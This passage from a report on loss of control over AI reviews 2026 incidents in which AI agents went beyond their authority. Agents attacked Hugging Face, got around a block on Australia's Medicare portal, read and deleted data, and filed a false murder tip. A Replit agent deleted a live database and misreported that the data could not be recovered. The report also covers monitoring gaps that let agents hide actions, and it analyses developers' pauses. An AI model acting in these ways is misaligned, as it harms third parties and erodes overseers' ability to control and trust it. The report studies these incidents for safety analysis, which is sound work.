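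OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The agents entered Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own alert came on 19 July, and it linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

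People and AI were both at fault. Staff could have stopped the test in June, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and one agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as arguably unauthorised.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the episode a significant loss of control. It does not meet this report's definition, because OpenAI could still stop the runs and quarantine the model once it understood what was happening. But for more than a week, the people who could have stopped the agents did not know they needed to.

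The breach of an Australian government portal is more worrying in one respect, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency took the portal offline five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials rated the impact as low.

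Anthropic's security tests involved a larger human error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests left the connection on. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July and a fourth by September. Hindustan Times reports that one model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed, and another downloaded user data and deleted records. A third compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth uploaded malicious software that real systems installed.

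In October Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while performing example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a clearer error by a model, which submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

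Much less is known about the other two developers. In May a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Axios reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems before release.

Outside testers have had incidents too. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. The agents tried to reach private data on the live website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch noticed the activity but could not confirm Trajectory's statement that the agents ran on Gemini.

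| Case | Where the AI was running | Harm | Who noticed first | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's testing | Agents copied a company's private code and data | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI had seen earlier signs | People and AI |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's testing | Agent read non-public statistics | OpenAI, after about eight weeks | Mainly AI |
| Four Anthropic security tests | Tests that a partner built for Anthropic | Models read or deleted data; real systems installed malicious software | Anthropic, in later reviews | Mainly people |
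| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic's testing | False tip, which never reached investigators | Anthropic, after about ten weeks | People and AI |
| Gemini, May | Security testing | Model entered three companies' systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Testing before release | Model entered real systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs' testing | Agents tried to obtain private data | Epoch AI | People and AI |

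Six of the seven rows concern developers testing their own models. The targets were companies and civil agencies, but neither they nor any army had given the AI authority to make decisions, so the cases are not examples of civilian or military delegation. They support the risk of failures inside AI developers more directly than either main pathway.

How much weight the incidents deserve depends on how typical the tests were. A security test with the safeguards off is designed to find out what a model can attack, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its July cases. The Medicare and Philadelphia incidents are better evidence about ordinary use because the agents were doing ordinary tasks.

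Suppose the probability of seeing such cases is 0.8 if developer-internal failure is the most likely route to loss of control, and 0.5 under each of the other three answers. If all four answers start at 25%, the developer-internal answer rises to 35% and the others fall to 22% each. A sceptic who expects testing accidents under every answer might choose 0.7 and 0.6 instead, which raises the developer-internal answer only to 28%. The civilian and military pathways remain equally likely in both versions.

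### Failures in ordinary companies and armed forces

Surveys suggest that failures are common at companies that deploy agents. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed by Salt Security had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a higher figure for firms whose business or customers were affected. Salt sells security software, and "suspected" could cover anything from a strange log entry to a theft. But if Salt's figure held for only 1,000 companies worldwide, about 500 would have confirmed or suspected a case, compared with the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger.

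Cases often become public because the victim complains. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, said a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him he could not recover the data, but he did. The agent had disobeyed an instruction, and people had also given it access to live records it did not need for the work. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

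This is a civilian failure in the strict sense, because a customer had given the agent the authority it misused. It was also easy to contain, since Lemkin noticed quickly and the damage was limited to one project.

The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats off California in the summer of 2025. In one, a boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters reported both that August and attributed them to a combination of software failures and human error. Both happened in tests of machines with narrow autonomy, so they are weak evidence about AI in command decisions.

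### Missing denominators and unequal disclosure

We can't calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents unless we also know how often the AI could have failed. Anthropic's reviews are unusual because they include a total. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company found its four security cases among 481 million records of model activity, or about one in 120 million.

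That rate is probably too low to be useful. Models that had no internet connection could not have broken into an outside company, so this kind of failure may have been impossible in most of the transcripts. If only 4,000 of them came from tests with an accidental connection, the rate would be one in a thousand. The total also depends on what reviewers look for; the false police tip emerged only later.

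The table uses invented figures to show how disclosure can reverse a comparison.

| | Developers | Ordinary companies | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| Incidents | 50 | 400 | 20 |
| Share that becomes public | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Public incidents, on average | 40 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Companies had eight times as many incidents as developers, but a reader of the news would think developers had twice as many as companies. The incident rate per task is nearly equal for developers and companies, and much higher for armed forces. Yet with these figures, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that the public would not hear of any military incident.

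In practice, even developers disclose incidents incompletely. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face case. That period leaves out the June alert and the agents' last week inside OpenAI's systems.

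Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Better detection can also make an improving company look worse. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may announce many old incidents in a short time. It now monitors training in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Researchers should therefore plot incidents by the date they happened and record the discovery date separately.

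Near misses create a similar problem. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. A developer that publishes such cases will have a longer list of incidents than one that reports only cases in which somebody was harmed.

### Developers' pauses

OpenAI withdrew authority from its models several times in 2026. After incidents with a model that works for long periods, OpenAI paused its deployment, then restored limited access after testing new safeguards, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*.

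The Hugging Face incident led to a broader stop. OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

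A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A condition like this is more informative than a suspension for a fixed number of days, if outsiders can check whether the company has met it.

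The pauses are good evidence that developers could still stop their models in 2026 and that competition did not prevent it. They are weaker evidence that developers could stop for long, because the two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and a developer with a two-month lead could pause for that long without losing its lead.

One of OpenAI's new rules gives a real decision back to people. If the company's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses level 4 on the authority scale, because flagged work stops unless somebody clears it.

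But people still depend on AI to raise the alarm. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so a competitor could save money by doing without it. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

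### When companies and armed forces reverse course

The Pentagon replaced a supplier when it moved classified work off Claude, which is different from returning a decision to a human. To classify a reversal, we should ask who now makes the choice the AI used to make.

Several companies have returned work from AI to people, mostly in customer service. McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering at more than 100 US restaurants in July 2024, and staff took the orders again. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, and admitted it had been wrong to call them redundant. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human agents again that year because its chief executive thought cost-cutting had lowered quality, but its AI assistant continued to handle most enquiries.

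These reversals were possible because the companies still had suitable staff or could hire them quickly. Taking a drive-through order is also easy to relearn.

Some companies are narrowing permissions instead. Hindustan Times cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. Such restrictions do not necessarily return any decisions to people. If a bank cuts an agent's payment limit from £10,000 to £1,000, people again decide on payments between those amounts. But if it only blocks the agent from reading personnel files, the agent may approve as many payments as before.

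The clearest public military reversal is small. After the drone-boat accidents, the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause restricted one supplier but did not put crews back on boats, and the Pentagon kept asking Congress for money to buy unmanned systems.

| Reversal | What changed | Who decides now? |
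|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Models stopped training or using tools for days or weeks | People decided when to resume; models then continued under tighter limits |
| Anthropic's internet restriction | Models lost live access in internal evaluations | People decide when to restore it |
| McDonald's | Trial of automated ordering ended | Staff |
| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts cancelled | Staff, alongside the bot |
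| Klarna | More human agents | AI for most enquiries, people for others |
| US banks | Narrower access, reportedly | Depends on the permission |
| Navy drone boats | One software contract paused | Unclear |

Under either pathway, people in 2024 to 2026 would still be able to take back most of the authority they had given AI, at least in peacetime and while companies keep their staff. The few known cases fit this.

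The customer-service reversals count slightly against the civilian pathway, because companies brought people back while their competitors were free to automate. If the probability of seeing these reversals is 0.7 when the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.8 when the arms-race pathway is, the probability that the civilian pathway is dominant falls from 50% to 47%. Even that drop is too large, since companies seldom announce that they tried to return to human work and failed.
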